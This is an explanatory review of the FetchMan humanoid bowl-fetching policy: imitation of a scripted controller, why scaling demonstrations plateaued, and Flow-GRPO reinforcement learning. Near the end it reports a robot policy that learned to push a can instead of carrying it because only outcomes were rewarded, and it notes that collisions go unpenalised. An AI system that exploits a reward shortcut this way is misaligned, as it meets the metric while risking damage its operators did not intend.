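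Finally, the program adds a small random error to each command before the low-level controllers receive it. The errors make the robot drift a little, and the scripted controller, which reads the robot's true position, corrects the drift, so the recordings contain examples of small corrections. Without the errors, nearly every recording would show a smooth, accurate movement, and the policy could learn to replay that movement without using the images. In *MolmoB0T*, the errors are proportional to the size of the movement. An arm command that moves the hand 5 cm typically gets an error of half a centimeter, while a command to stay still gets none.

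Rayyan and colleagues do not list friction, weight or joint damping among the properties they randomize, although *MolmoB0T* varies all three. This is surprising because simulated walking relies so much on such variation. FetchMan's randomization mainly prepares the policy for differences in appearance and position. The demonstrations would not have prepared it for a real bowl that was more slippery than the simulated ones.

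### The size and cost of the dataset

The roughly 150,000 bowl demonstrations total about 650 hours. At ten per second, that gives the policy about 23 million moments to learn from.

Rayyan and colleagues report that a single NVIDIA L40S graphics processor generated about 100 episodes per minute. At that rate, 150,000 episodes would take 25 hours, but they put the total at about 40 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and do not explain the difference. By either figure, one processor produced the dataset in less than two days, 16 to 26 times as fast as a robot working in real time.

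### What "150,000 scenes" means

Adrien's headline describes a robot that learned in 150,000 virtual worlds, which is fair if a "world" is a furnished virtual building or set of rooms. The three scene sets contain about 232,000 of these, enough for each demonstration to have its own. The scenes differ in layout, furniture and clutter, which Adrien explains is meant to stop the robot from memorizing a few situations and failing when its surroundings change.

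The robot sees very little of each scene. A ten-room house typically contributes one demonstration of about 16 seconds, and the bowl is already in view when it starts. A few programs generate the layouts, so the layouts share any patterns those programs tend to produce. Rayyan and colleagues do not report how many different bowls the robot practiced on, and this can't be inferred from the number of scenes.

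The behavior varies much less than the rooms because one scripted controller performs every demonstration. The routes, body heights and grasps differ, but in every full episode the robot walks to the standoff and then goes through the same four phases under the same rules. No demonstration shows another way of doing the task, such as raising the arm during the last few steps of the walk. According to Rayyan and colleagues, more demonstrations eventually stopped helping because of the controller's hidden phases.

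It is also unclear how much the number of scenes helped. Rayyan and colleagues did not test it separately from the number of demonstrations, but *MolmoB0T* did, for a tabletop arm picking up objects. Keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 and varying how many environments they came from made little difference in simulation or in 30 real trials per policy. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 within a fixed set of environments did help. The paper suggests that varied object shapes and movements matter more than varied backgrounds, perhaps because the image encoder has already learned to cope with different surroundings. It also cautions that each environment contains several rooms, so even the smallest set may have been varied enough. Layout could matter more for FetchMan, since its robot, unlike a fixed arm, has to walk around furniture.

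## Why copying more demonstrations stopped helping

Rayyan and colleagues' explanation of why more demonstrations stopped helping is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Other work from 2026 shows that copying can fall short even when the learner has all the information its teacher has.

### How FetchMan-Bench measures success

Rayyan and colleagues score policies in simulation on FetchMan-Bench, a set of 100 fixed starts in scenes not used in training. Every policy faces the same starts, so none gets easier rooms. The benchmark has separate success rates for the grasp-only test and the full task.

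The scores are probably a little too high. Rayyan and colleagues save versions of the network, called checkpoints, during training and report the best one's score on the same 100 starts used to choose it, so the score includes some luck. If ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 67% and their errors were independent, the best score among them on 100 starts would average about 74%. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. A separate set of starts for the final score would have avoided the problem.

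Rayyan and colleagues say they are releasing the benchmark, including its scenes and scoring. It is less clear whether anyone outside the project can run or retrain the policy. The UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab's August 2026 news item on FetchMan doesn't mention code or trained weights. In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) released the *MolmoB0T* episode generator, on which FetchMan's is modeled, along with that project's training code and 1.7 million recorded trajectories. Someone would still have to adapt the generator to the G1.

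### The plateau

The policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations completed the full task from 40 of the 100 starts. With 50,000 demonstrations it completed 67, and with 150,000 it again completed 67. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance from one set of starts to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{100}} \approx 0.047$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of starts. That is 4.7 percentage points.

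The rise from 40% to 67% is much too large to be chance, but the plateau is less certain. If each score has a standard error of 4.7 points, the difference between two scores on the plateau has a standard error of about 6.6 points, or somewhat less because both policies faced the same starts. A real gain of several points could have gone unnoticed.

The last increase in data, from 50,000 to 150,000 demonstrations, was also only threefold, while the previous one, from 5,000 to 50,000, was tenfold. If every tenfold increase added 27 points, a threefold increase would add about 13, for a score of 80%. The policy scored well below that, so the returns from more data probably did shrink, but 100 starts are too few to tell whether improvement stopped or only slowed.

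### The hidden phase

Rayyan and colleagues' explanation begins with how the scripted controller works. Its command at time $t$ depends on both the state of the simulated world, $s_t$, and the phase it is in, $k_t$:

$$a_t = \pi_{\text{ctrl}}(s_t, k_t)$$

The policy receives only the observation $o_t$, in which moments from different phases can look almost the same. For example, in one recording the robot is still walking, a step short of its standoff. In another, it has just arrived and is about to reach. In both, its arms are forward, its gripper is open, and the bowl is about the same size in the picture. The recorded command moves the robot forward in the first case and raises the arm in the second.

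More recordings from the same controller contain more such pairs in the same proportions. They give the policy a better estimate of how often each command goes with this view, but no way to tell which one is right this time. Even a perfect imitator could only reproduce the mixture

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid o) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid o)\; p_{\text{ctrl}}(a \mid o, k)$$

Here $P(k \mid o)$ is the share of recorded moments with observation $o$ in which the controller was in phase $k$, and $p_{\text{ctrl}}(a \mid o, k)$ is how often it gave command $a$ when the observation was $o$ and the phase was $k$.

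Flow matching does not remove this problem. It keeps the policy from blending the two commands into half a step and half a reach, just as it keeps the hand from aiming between the two sides of the bowl's rim. Either side of the rim can lead to a good grasp, but the policy can still reach one step too early, and then the hand misses.

A small risk of reaching early also adds up. Suppose that during the last part of the walk, 10% of the recorded moments that look like the current one come from the reach phase. A perfect imitator will then start to reach with a probability of 10%. It has no memory and draws new noise for every action chunk, so it takes the same risk again every 0.8 seconds. The probability of at least one early reach in $n$ chunks is

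$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

The chance that the imitator has reached early is 19% after two chunks, 34% after four (3.2 seconds) and 47% after six. The controller never reached early in these recordings, because it stores its phase and switches only once, on arrival. The imitator behaves worse than the controller even though it matches the recorded proportions at every moment.

In this example, a policy that always took the more common command would keep walking and never reach early, so the missing phase doesn't make the task impossible from images. But behavior cloning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded proportions, even where departing from them would help.

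Rayyan and colleagues give an example of one start where the copied policy fails as their explanation predicts. The policy begins to grasp as soon as the bowl is nearby and misses because it is still too far away. One chosen example can't show how many of the failures happened this way.

### The imitation gap

The general argument is older than FetchMan. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, used the term "imitation gap" for the difference between a teacher that acts on privileged information and the policy a student learns by copying it. They proved that an ideal student, with a network flexible enough to represent any policy, learns

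$$\pi^{\text{IL}}_{f}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

The function $f$ reduces the full state $S$ to what the student observes, and $\mu$ describes how often each state occurs in training. The student learns the teacher's action probabilities averaged over all the states that look alike to the student. FetchMan's mixture over phases is a special case in which the phase is part of the hidden state.

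One of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student starts in the middle and sees only a short distance. The teacher went left from the middle half the time and right the other half, so the student learns to step left or right at random until it is close enough to see one of the ends. If the corridor extends four squares each way and the student can see one square ahead, it takes 13 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal is not there takes an average of 7.

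Weihs and colleagues also measured the effect in a two-dimensional version of this task. They paired students with teachers that could see equally far or farther, and trained each pairing 25 times. Students came close to the best possible result when their teacher saw no farther than they did, but did much worse when it saw even slightly farther. The largest differences in view did not always produce the worst results.

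Hidden information is likely to be less of a problem for FetchMan's policy than for the student in the corridor. The student sees nothing in the corridor that indicates where the goal is, while FetchMan's bowl is in the picture from the start and its apparent size indicates how far away it is.

Weihs and colleagues proposed a remedy called ADVISOR, which combines copying with reinforcement learning. A second network learns only to copy the teacher. Where it reproduces the teacher's actions well, ADVISOR trains the main policy mostly by copying, and elsewhere mostly by reward. The weight on copying is

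$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ measures how far the second network's action probabilities are from the teacher's in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. For FetchMan, this would presumably mean copying the controller in mid-walk and relying on reward near the handoff.

FetchMan instead copies first and uses reward afterwards. Weihs and colleagues showed that this order can fail badly, using a task with several doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student can discover only by trial and error. Another gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher is told which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student isn't told, so it learns to pick at random among the doors that need no code. To improve through reward, it would have to unlearn this habit and then find the code by luck. FetchMan starts from a much better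 position because its copied policy already succeeds in two-thirds of its attempts.

Rayyan and colleagues also cite *LEAD* (2025), which concerns the same mismatch between learner and expert in self-driving.

### Covariate shift

Copied policies can also fail because small errors build up, even when no information is hidden from the policy. If the robot's hand drifts two centimeters off the recorded path, the next images differ slightly from the recorded ones. The policy's next command is then a little less reliable, and the hand may drift farther. Researchers call this covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions lead to.

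Because the phase is hidden, even a perfect copy of the controller would make mistakes in situations that the demonstrations cover thousands of times. Covariate shift is a separate problem that affects only imperfect copies, in situations the demonstrations barely cover, but in practice the hidden phase can lead to it. For example, when the robot reaches too early, it ends up with its arm extended and the bowl out of range. The scripted controller never gets into that position, so no demonstration shows how to pull back and take another step.

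Covariate shift could also produce a plateau. Thousands more recordings of the same routine add few new situations, so they do little to help a policy that strays from it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this argument for robot arms in *DISCODEMO*. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated demonstrator and rewarded it for finding different successful ways to do each task. They then trained a separate copy of the same policy on 3,000 demonstrations from each of several sources. Across four simulated tasks, the copy trained on the varied demonstrations averaged 62% success, compared with 40% for the best of the other sources. Without the reward for variety, the demonstrator settled on fast, direct movements, and policies that copied it recovered poorly from their own deviations.

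This result counts against a simple version of the hidden-phase argument. A random number determined how the demonstrator did the task in each attempt, and the copying policy never received that number. Park and colleagues therefore hid more from the policy in this respect, yet it did better, probably because most of the alternatives worked, as with the two sides of the rim. Hidden information seriously harms the policy only when at least one of the conflicting commands fails.

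FetchMan's random command errors and varied starting postures already provide some protection against covariate shift. But they produce only small deviations from one routine.

### Testing the explanation

The hidden phase matters less if the policy can infer it from its inputs. Inferring it should be easy for most of the task. A half-closed gripper around the rim suggests the "close" phase, and a bowl above the table suggests "lift". The phases are hardest to tell apart at the handoff, where the robot's posture is the same just before and just after the switch. Even there, a policy that estimated distance accurately enough could infer whether the robot had arrived.

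Rayyan and colleagues left out a short history to save computing, but they acknowledge that including it would probably make the phase partly recoverable. A history of four moments would increase the image tokens at every training step from 672 to 2,688.

*FetchMan* does not include two simpler tests of its explanation for the plateau. The first is to give the policy the phase as one extra number in simulation. If the plateau disappeared, that would be strong evidence for the explanation, even though such a policy could not run on the real robot without some way to track the phase. The second is to give the policy past body measurements without past images, which would add only 14 numbers per moment.

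Early reaching after the walk is unlikely to explain most of the copied policy's failures. The policy failed in 25 of 100 attempts that started at the standoff, where it only had to grasp the object, and in 33 of 100 attempts at the full task. That leaves only about 8 of the 33 full-task failures for the walk and the handoff to explain. This split is rough because each test had only 100 starts, and confusion between the later phases may cause some of the grasping failures.

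It is also hard to tell how far the policy falls short of the scripted controller it copies. Rayyan and colleagues write that copying levels off below the controller's performance, but they don't report the controller's success rate on the 100 starts. The policy would have a lot left to learn from a controller that succeeded 95% of the time, but very little from one that succeeded 70% of the time. The filtering of the recordings doesn't settle this, since the controller may sometimes complete its phases without the robot holding the bowl.

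The network's design matters too. Full-task success in simulation fell from 67% to 42% when Rayyan and colleagues replaced the DINOv3 image encoder with SigLIP, and to 45% when they used absolute joint targets instead of deltas. The controller's phases stayed hidden in all three cases, so hidden phases can't be the only thing that determines how well copying works. A better encoder, or one that training could adjust, might have raised the plateau. But the frozen encoder doesn't cap success at 67%, because reinforcement learning later raised the same network to 83%.

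Rayyan and colleagues concede that a controller with smoother and more varied transitions could raise the ceiling, but object that somebody would have to tune it by hand for every task, which is the work they hoped to avoid by generating data at scale. They also treat the ceiling as intrinsic to any fixed scripted demonstrator, which is too strong a claim. By their own account, *MolmoB0T* reports 100% success on bowls from copying alone, and its demonstrator also worked through phases. A scripted demonstrator with phases therefore need not hold a policy to 67%, although the comparison doesn't show that FetchMan's explanation is wrong, because *MolmoB0T* used different robots and did not have to control a walking humanoid.

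### When nothing is hidden

*Estimate, Don't Imitate* (Shcherba, Abel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that copying can fail for other reasons. The researchers trained simulated experts on five tasks, recorded 10,000 episodes of each, and trained a flow-matching policy to copy each expert. Each policy received the same full state as its expert, including object positions and speeds, and the expert always gave the same command in the same state.

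| Task | Expert | Copy | Copy, three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves a ball to a goal | 96.2% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Arm pushes a cube to a goal | 99.0% | 45.7% | 86.8% |
| Arm tilts a tray with a spiral maze | 96.8% | 23.6% | 83.2% |
| Arm tilts an open tray | 84.6% | 4.4% | 36.5% |
| Robot hand turns a cube | 82.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The copies fell short on all five tasks. Longer training closed much of the gap on most of them, which suggests that the copies were learning slowly. It hardly helped on the cube-turning task, where a simpler network, up to four times the expert's size, also stayed at or below 7%. Shcherba and colleagues suggest that small errors led the copies into states that the recordings covered poorly, where further errors accumulated.

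They varied the length of training and kept the number of demonstrations fixed, so their experiment differs from FetchMan's. Their result still means that a gap between a copy and its teacher doesn't by itself show that information is missing. It also suggests that the policy with 150,000 demonstrations may not have trained long enough to benefit from the additional data.

Shcherba and colleagues kept the expert and trained a network only to estimate the missing state from camera images, so the expert could act on that estimate. In simulation, this beat copying from images on every task, and on a real arm it pushed a cube to its goal in 19 of 25 trials. A similar design for FetchMan would keep the scripted controller, which would still track its own phase. But the controller also needs a map of the free floor and the robot's position on it, and estimating those from a moving head camera would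 be much harder than locating a cube with calibrated cameras.

### Why not ask the teacher for corrections?

The standard remedy for covariate shift is DAgger, short for "data aggregation". Training starts with ordinary behavior cloning. The resulting policy then performs the task itself, and the training program records the command the teacher would have given in each situation the policy reaches. It adds these corrections to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

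Rayyan and colleagues' argument against adding demonstrations also applies to these corrections. The corrections would come from the same scripted controller, and each would depend on a phase that the policy does not receive, so two similar views could still be paired with conflicting commands, regardless of what was steering the robot at the time.

DAgger could still help with the part of the problem caused by unfamiliar situations. If the robot reached too early, a controller still in its walking phase would label that moment with a command to keep walking, the kind of recovery FetchMan's demonstrations lack. The controller would first have to be extended to plan a new route or choose a new grasp from positions it never gets into by itself, and somebody would have to decide which phase it should be in.

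DAgger can work with a privileged teacher, as it does in VIRAL, another system for humanoid loco-manipulation. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, also used it to train a robot arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target. The teacher knew where every object was, but the student lost sight of objects whenever the arm blocked the camera, so different situations could look the same to it.

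The student succeeded in 87.8% of simulated trials after training with DAgger and 66.7% after copying only the teacher's own attempts. Both methods used 26,373 labeled moments, so the difference came from which situations the labels covered. With its full training, the student reached 90.7%, compared with 96.7% for the teacher.

However, Boyalakuntla and colleagues also gave their student a plan and a memory of earlier observations. The teacher produced the plan in simulation before each attempt, predicting where the arm and the objects would be at each step. FetchMan's policy has neither a plan nor a memory, so DAgger alone would probably help it less.

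## How reinforcement learning improved the copied policy

To get past the plateau, Rayyan and colleagues let the policy trained to copy 150,000 demonstrations attempt the task in simulation, and rewarded it for picking up the bowl. They used Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for flow-matching models. Liu, Liu and colleagues developed it for image generators in *Flow-GRPO* (2025), where it raised one generator's accuracy at drawing the right number, color and arrangement of objects from 63% to 95%.

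### Why flow matching complicates reinforcement learning

To make successful actions more probable, the training program has to calculate how probable the policy's action was and how changes to the network would alter that probability. This is easy for a policy that outputs probabilities directly, such as 70% for stepping forward and 30% for reaching. But FetchMan's policy draws 240 random numbers and turns them step by step into a chunk of commands, without calculating the probability of that chunk.

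In principle, a program can compute the probability by tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the path it follows. Liu and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who applied reinforcement learning to flow-matching robot policies in *πRL*, add that it is inaccurate when the flow has only a few steps.

Liu and colleagues also worry about too little exploration, because everything after the starting noise is fixed. This is probably a smaller problem for FetchMan, because its policy draws new starting noise every 0.8 seconds, so two attempts from the same position would still drift apart.

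Some methods work around the missing probability without changing the flow. Rayyan and colleagues mention one in which a second policy learns to choose the starting noise. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another that replaces the probability with a stand-in computed from the flow-matching error.

### Adding noise at each flow step

Flow-GRPO makes every step of the flow random. Instead of moving to one definite next point, the policy draws the next point from a bell curve:

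$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(A^{\tau} + \hat{v}_{\theta}\,\Delta\tau,\;\; \sigma_{\tau}^{2}\,\Delta\tau\right), \qquad \sigma_{\tau} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}}$$

The first entry in the brackets is the center of the bell curve and the second is its variance, which is the same for each of the 240 numbers. The constant $\eta$ sets the overall noise level. Rayyan and colleagues do not give its value, but Liu and colleagues used 0.7 for images. With $\eta = 0.7$, $\sigma_{\tau}$ is 2.1 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.7 halfway through and 0.23 at $\tau = 0.9$, so the policy explores mostly in the early steps. The formula gives infinite noise at $\tau = 0$, so a program has to treat the first step separately.

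A draw from a bell curve with a known center and width has a simple probability formula. The training program can therefore compare how probable the same step is before and after a change to the network. If $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the center under the network that made the attempt and $\mu_{\theta}$ the center under the changed network, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{\lVert A^{\tau+\Delta\tau}-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^{2}-\lVert A^{\tau+\Delta\tau}-\mu_{\theta}\rVert^{2}}{2\,\sigma_{\tau}^{2}\,\Delta\tau}\right)$$

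After a successful attempt, training moves the centers toward the numbers the policy drew, and after a failure it moves them away. For example, if a number has a center of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the policy drew 0.60, moving the center to 0.52 makes that draw about 4.6% more probable.

### The drift correction

Adding noise and changing nothing else would spread the outputs too widely, and the robot would start reinforcement learning with a clumsier policy than the one it had copied. Liu and colleagues therefore also changed the direction of each step. They wrote down how the distribution of outputs evolves with and without noise, and solved for the direction that makes the two match at every $\tau$. In their paper, time runs from data to noise. Converted to the direction used for FetchMan, their result is

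$$\hat{v}_{\theta} = v_{\theta} + \frac{\sigma_{\tau}^{2}}{2(1-\tau)}\left(\tau v_{\theta} - A^{\tau}\right)$$

The quantity $A^{\tau} - \tau v_{\theta}$ is the network's estimate of the noise still mixed into the commands. The correction removes some of this noise at each step to offset the new noise being added.

The correction has a large effect. Suppose the correct outputs followed a bell curve with variance 1, and the program added noise at Liu and colleagues' level from $\tau = 0.1$ onward in very small steps. The variance of the outputs would stay at 1 with the correction but would be about 2.1 without it.

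Rayyan and colleagues never define the $\hat{v}_{\theta}$ in their transition. They say that the noise schedule keeps the output distribution the same, but this is true only if $\hat{v}_{\theta}$ includes the correction, which the hat may well indicate. The signs are also easy to get wrong. The equations printed in *πRL* appear to keep Liu and colleagues' signs even though time runs the other way there. Taken literally, those equations would change the distribution, though the code may still be correct.

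Reinforcement learning is still possible without the correction. Chen, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that uses the plain flow step as the center and has a small network learn how much noise to add. The probabilities are still exact, but they belong to a policy that at first behaves differently from the copied one.

Even the corrected process matches the original only when the steps are small. If all steps are equal and the program adds noise at the last one too, the noise left in the output at $\eta = 0.7$ has a standard deviation of about 0.02 with 40 steps, 0.07 with 10 and 0.16 with 5, compared with 1 for the starting noise. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues' 40-step images looked the same with and without noise, while 10 and 5 steps gave blurred details and shifted colors. They still trained on the 10-step images, because the reward could rank them, and tested with 40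 steps and no noise. Rayyan and colleagues don't say whether FetchMan's policy keeps the added noise when they test it.

### One update

For each update, the program picks 32 tasks, each with its own scene, bowl and starting position. The policy attempts each task eight times, and the program resets the simulator to exactly the same state before each attempt. The eight attempts form a group and differ only in the policy's random draws, so a difference in outcome cannot come from an easier room or a closer bowl.

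An update therefore uses 256 attempts. At 16 seconds each, these would take more than an hour on a real robot, and somebody would have to put the robot and the bowl back in exactly the same place before every attempt. Rayyan and colleagues call this infeasible outside simulation.

An attempt has a return $R_i$ of 1 if the robot fetches the target and 0 if it does not. The program converts returns into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

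$$\text{adv}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. This comparison is the "group-relative" part of GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which came from work on mathematical reasoning in language models. Many other reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict an attempt's expected return, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

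If six of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 \approx +0.58$ and each failure $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 \approx -1.73$.

| Successes in 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
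| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight, so the program learns mostly from the one successful attempt on a hard start and the one failed attempt on an easy start.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to compare, so the program drops the group. This is common practice. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), which trained robot arms with groups of eight and the same kind of reward, also drops such groups. *CSO* (Xiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does too, but it draws new starts until it has enough mixed groups, meaning those with both successes and failures. Rayyan and colleagues apparently do not replace the groups they drop, so a policy that produces few mixed groups learns from less data in each update.

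Every flow step in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether or not the step affected the outcome. If the robot walks well but then fumbles the grasp, training penalizes the walking too. This evens out over many attempts because good walking is more common in successes than in failures.

The program then adjusts the network to increase the following quantity, averaged over flow steps:

$$\min\left(r \cdot \text{adv},\;\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\cdot \text{adv}\right)$$

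The clip function keeps the ratio $r$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.2$, making a step from a successful attempt more probable brings no further gain once the step is 20% more probable than before. The limit matters because a batch of attempts is weak evidence of how a very different policy would perform. Clipping has an effect only if the program adjusts the network several times on the same batch. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is always 1 when the network being trained is the one that made the attempts. Rayyan and colleagues do not state their value of $c$.

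This formula doesn't limit the update when a step from a failed attempt has become much more probable. In that case, $r$ is large and the advantage is negative, so a single step could dominate the whole update. Rayyan and colleagues add a second limit, called dual clipping, for such steps.

Failed attempts also last longer, because a success ends at the lift while a failure runs until time is up. Suppose the six successes in the example took 20 chunks each and the two failures took 40. Summed over chunks, the successes would have a total weight of $6 \times 20 \times 0.58 \approx 69$ and the failures $2 \times 40 \times 1.73 \approx 139$. The update would then mainly train the policy to avoid what it did in the failures. Rayyan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each attempt's contribution by $\bar{L}/L_i$, the average attempt length divided by the length of that attempt. Here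 the average is 25 chunks, so the factor is 1.25 for a success and 0.625 for a failure, and both totals come to about 87.

### The gains in simulation

After reinforcement learning, the policy completed the full task from 83 of the 100 benchmark starts, up from 67. The 16-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though picking the best checkpoint may have inflated both scores a little. Success on the grasp-only test rose from 75% to 79%, which could easily be due to chance.

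Rayyan and colleagues conclude that copying had already taught the policy to grasp well, and that reinforcement learning mostly fixed the transition from walking to reaching. Their example supports this. The copied policy reached too early and missed the bowl, but from the same start, the refined policy kept walking until the bowl was within reach and then grasped it.

The reward discourages early reaches, which copying did not penalize as long as their proportion matched the recordings. During reinforcement learning, these reaches occur mostly in failed attempts, so each update makes them less likely. The policy can improve without access to the controller's hidden phase because it only has to learn how large the bowl should look before the arm moves.

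The refined policy also has the same inputs as before, with no memory and no phase number, so the camera images and body measurements must already have contained the information it needed for the additional successes. Hidden phases can explain why copying went wrong, but they did not prevent a policy without memory from reaching 83%.

Reinforcement learning also trains the policy in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it would help with covariate shift too, and the gain doesn't show that hidden phases were the cause. Rayyan and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the policy needed a different training signal and not more data, but reinforcement learning supplied both, adding 256 new attempts by the policy itself with each update. Copying only the successful attempts, as Xiang and colleagues do at the start of their training, would have been a useful comparison. In a similar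 test on images, Liu and colleagues found that copying the best image in each group helped over time, but less than Flow-GRPO did.

### Why the full task ended up easier than the grasp

The refined policy did better on the full task (83%) than on the grasp-only test (79%), even though the full task includes a grasp and adds a walk that can go wrong. The difference may be due to chance, because its standard error is between 5 and 6 points.

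There are also reasons to expect it. In the grasp-only test the robot begins at a standoff, while in the full task it chooses where to stop. After reinforcement learning, it may stop at places from which its own grasp works better. Its posture may also matter. If the benchmark varies the starting posture as the grasp-only demonstrations did, the robot starts the grasp-only test in a more awkward posture than it has after a walk. If reinforcement learning used only full tasks, which Rayyan and colleagues do not make clear, the policy had no further practice at starting from a standoff.

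Any of these would make the grasp-only score a poor measure of how well the robot grasps after a walk. Judging by the two scores, the walk and the handoff caused only about 8 of the 33 full-task failures before reinforcement learning, yet reinforcement learning removed 16. So it probably improved some grasps too, if only by putting the robot in a better place to make them. Recording where the robot stood at the start of each reach would help settle this.

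### The run that did not improve

Rayyan and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the policy that had copied only 5,000 demonstrations. The policy started at 40%, fluctuated around that level for as many updates as the successful run, and never scored above 42%. They conclude that reinforcement learning cannot replace large-scale copying. They think a weak policy mostly produces groups in which all eight attempts fail, and the program drops those groups.

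A success rate of 40% is not low enough to make that happen by itself. If every start had a 40% chance of success, the share of mixed groups would be

$$1 - 0.6^{8} - 0.4^{8} \approx 0.98$$

or about 31 of the 32 groups. The stronger policy would actually have slightly fewer, because at 67% more groups succeed entirely. The explanation works only if success is very uneven across starts.

| Chance of success | Average | Mixed groups out of 32 |
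|---|---|---|
| 40% on every start | 40% | 31.4 |
| 67% on every start | 67% | 30.7 |
| 0% on half the starts, 80% on the rest | 40% | 13.3 |
| 0% on three-fifths of the starts, 100% on the rest | 40% | 0 |

Half of all groups would fail entirely only if about half the starts were nearly hopeless and the policy succeeded about 80% of the time on the others. That is possible, because a policy trained on few demonstrations might handle ordinary tables well and fail every time at low ones. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), robot policies succeeded in 33% of single attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92%. If every start had the same 33% chance of success, that second figure would have been almost 100%. The chance of success therefore varied between starts, but most starts were far from hopeless.

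Rayyan and colleagues could check their explanation by counting the groups that the program dropped. *FetchMan* does not report the share of groups dropped, but *Prism-GRPO* (2026) plots it over the course of training.

Results from other projects are mixed. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow spoken or written instructions. When the initial policy is weak, many groups fail entirely and training makes little progress. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, policies that started at 0% on five tasks stayed at 0%, but those that averaged 7.3% on the same tasks rose to 25.4%, and those at 28.2% rose to 50.4%. So in some settings, a policy that starts well below 40% can still improve.

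Reinforcement learning can also work when there are few demonstrations. With a single demonstration per task, the policies in *SimpleVLA-RL* had an average success rate of 48.9% on a set of tabletop tasks, and reinforcement learning raised it to 96.9%. Those policies started from a large network already trained on other robot data, which may have made up for having fewer demonstrations than FetchMan.

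The closest comparison is FetchMan's own policy for many kinds of object, which also started near 40% and reached 62%. Rayyan and colleagues expected more of its groups to fail entirely, so they doubled the number of groups to 64. They also added a small penalty for moving away from the copied policy. The result shows that a policy starting near 40% can improve, although it may have needed the changed settings to do so. Running the 5,000-demonstration policy with 64 groups would have been an obvious next test.

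Another possible cause is that, with little data to copy, the policy's grasps were so imprecise that success within a group was largely luck, which gave training nothing repeatable to reinforce. The settings may also have suited the stronger policy better. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, trained a flow-matching policy on seven tabletop tasks with a related method and three ways of setting the noise. None beat the copied policy's 65%. With a fixed amount of noise, three runs that differed only in their random seed averaged 32%, 47% and 51% over their last five evaluations. A method that adapted the noise to the situation stayed between 56% and 59%. They also found that 96% of the numbers in the part of the network that generates actions did not change over three updates, because the number format rounded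 small changes away.

That spread between seeds is a reason for caution about FetchMan's failure, which seems to come from a single run. It shows that the recipe can fail from a weaker start, but not how many demonstrations are enough. The policy trained on 50,000 demonstrations also scored 67%, so if reinforcement learning had raised it to 83% too, the other 100,000 would have been unnecessary for this score.

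### What the reward leaves open

Rayyan and colleagues chose a single reward because it matches what they measure and needs no tuning for different scenes and objects. VIRAL, by contrast, uses rewards that its developers shaped by hand. The drawback of FetchMan's simpler reward is that it depends only on whether the robot fetches the bowl in time.

*FetchMan* defines success only as a successful fetch, which ends when the robot lifts the bowl. It does not specify a minimum height or holding time, or mention any penalty for collisions. As far as the paper describes, a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the bowl earns the same reward as one that touches nothing else, provided the fetch still succeeds. The scripted controller kept its distance from furniture, and the copied policy presumably learned some of that behavior, but reinforcement learning does not reward the policy for keeping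 its distance.

Speed affects the reward only through the time limit. A fetch that takes 10 seconds and one that finishes just in time both earn a reward of 1. Policies may still get faster without a reward for speed, as in *VLA-RL* (2025), where attempts became shorter during training. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) rewards speed directly by subtracting 1 for every step before success.

Training on outcomes alone can also change how a robot does a task. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, the demonstrations showed an arm grasping a can, moving it and setting it down next to a pot. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can there instead. Pushing was quicker and met the goal, but it could spill an open can. FetchMan's robot has to lift the bowl, so pushing alone earns no reward. The robot could still learn to trap the bowl against a wall or press hard on the table while grasping.

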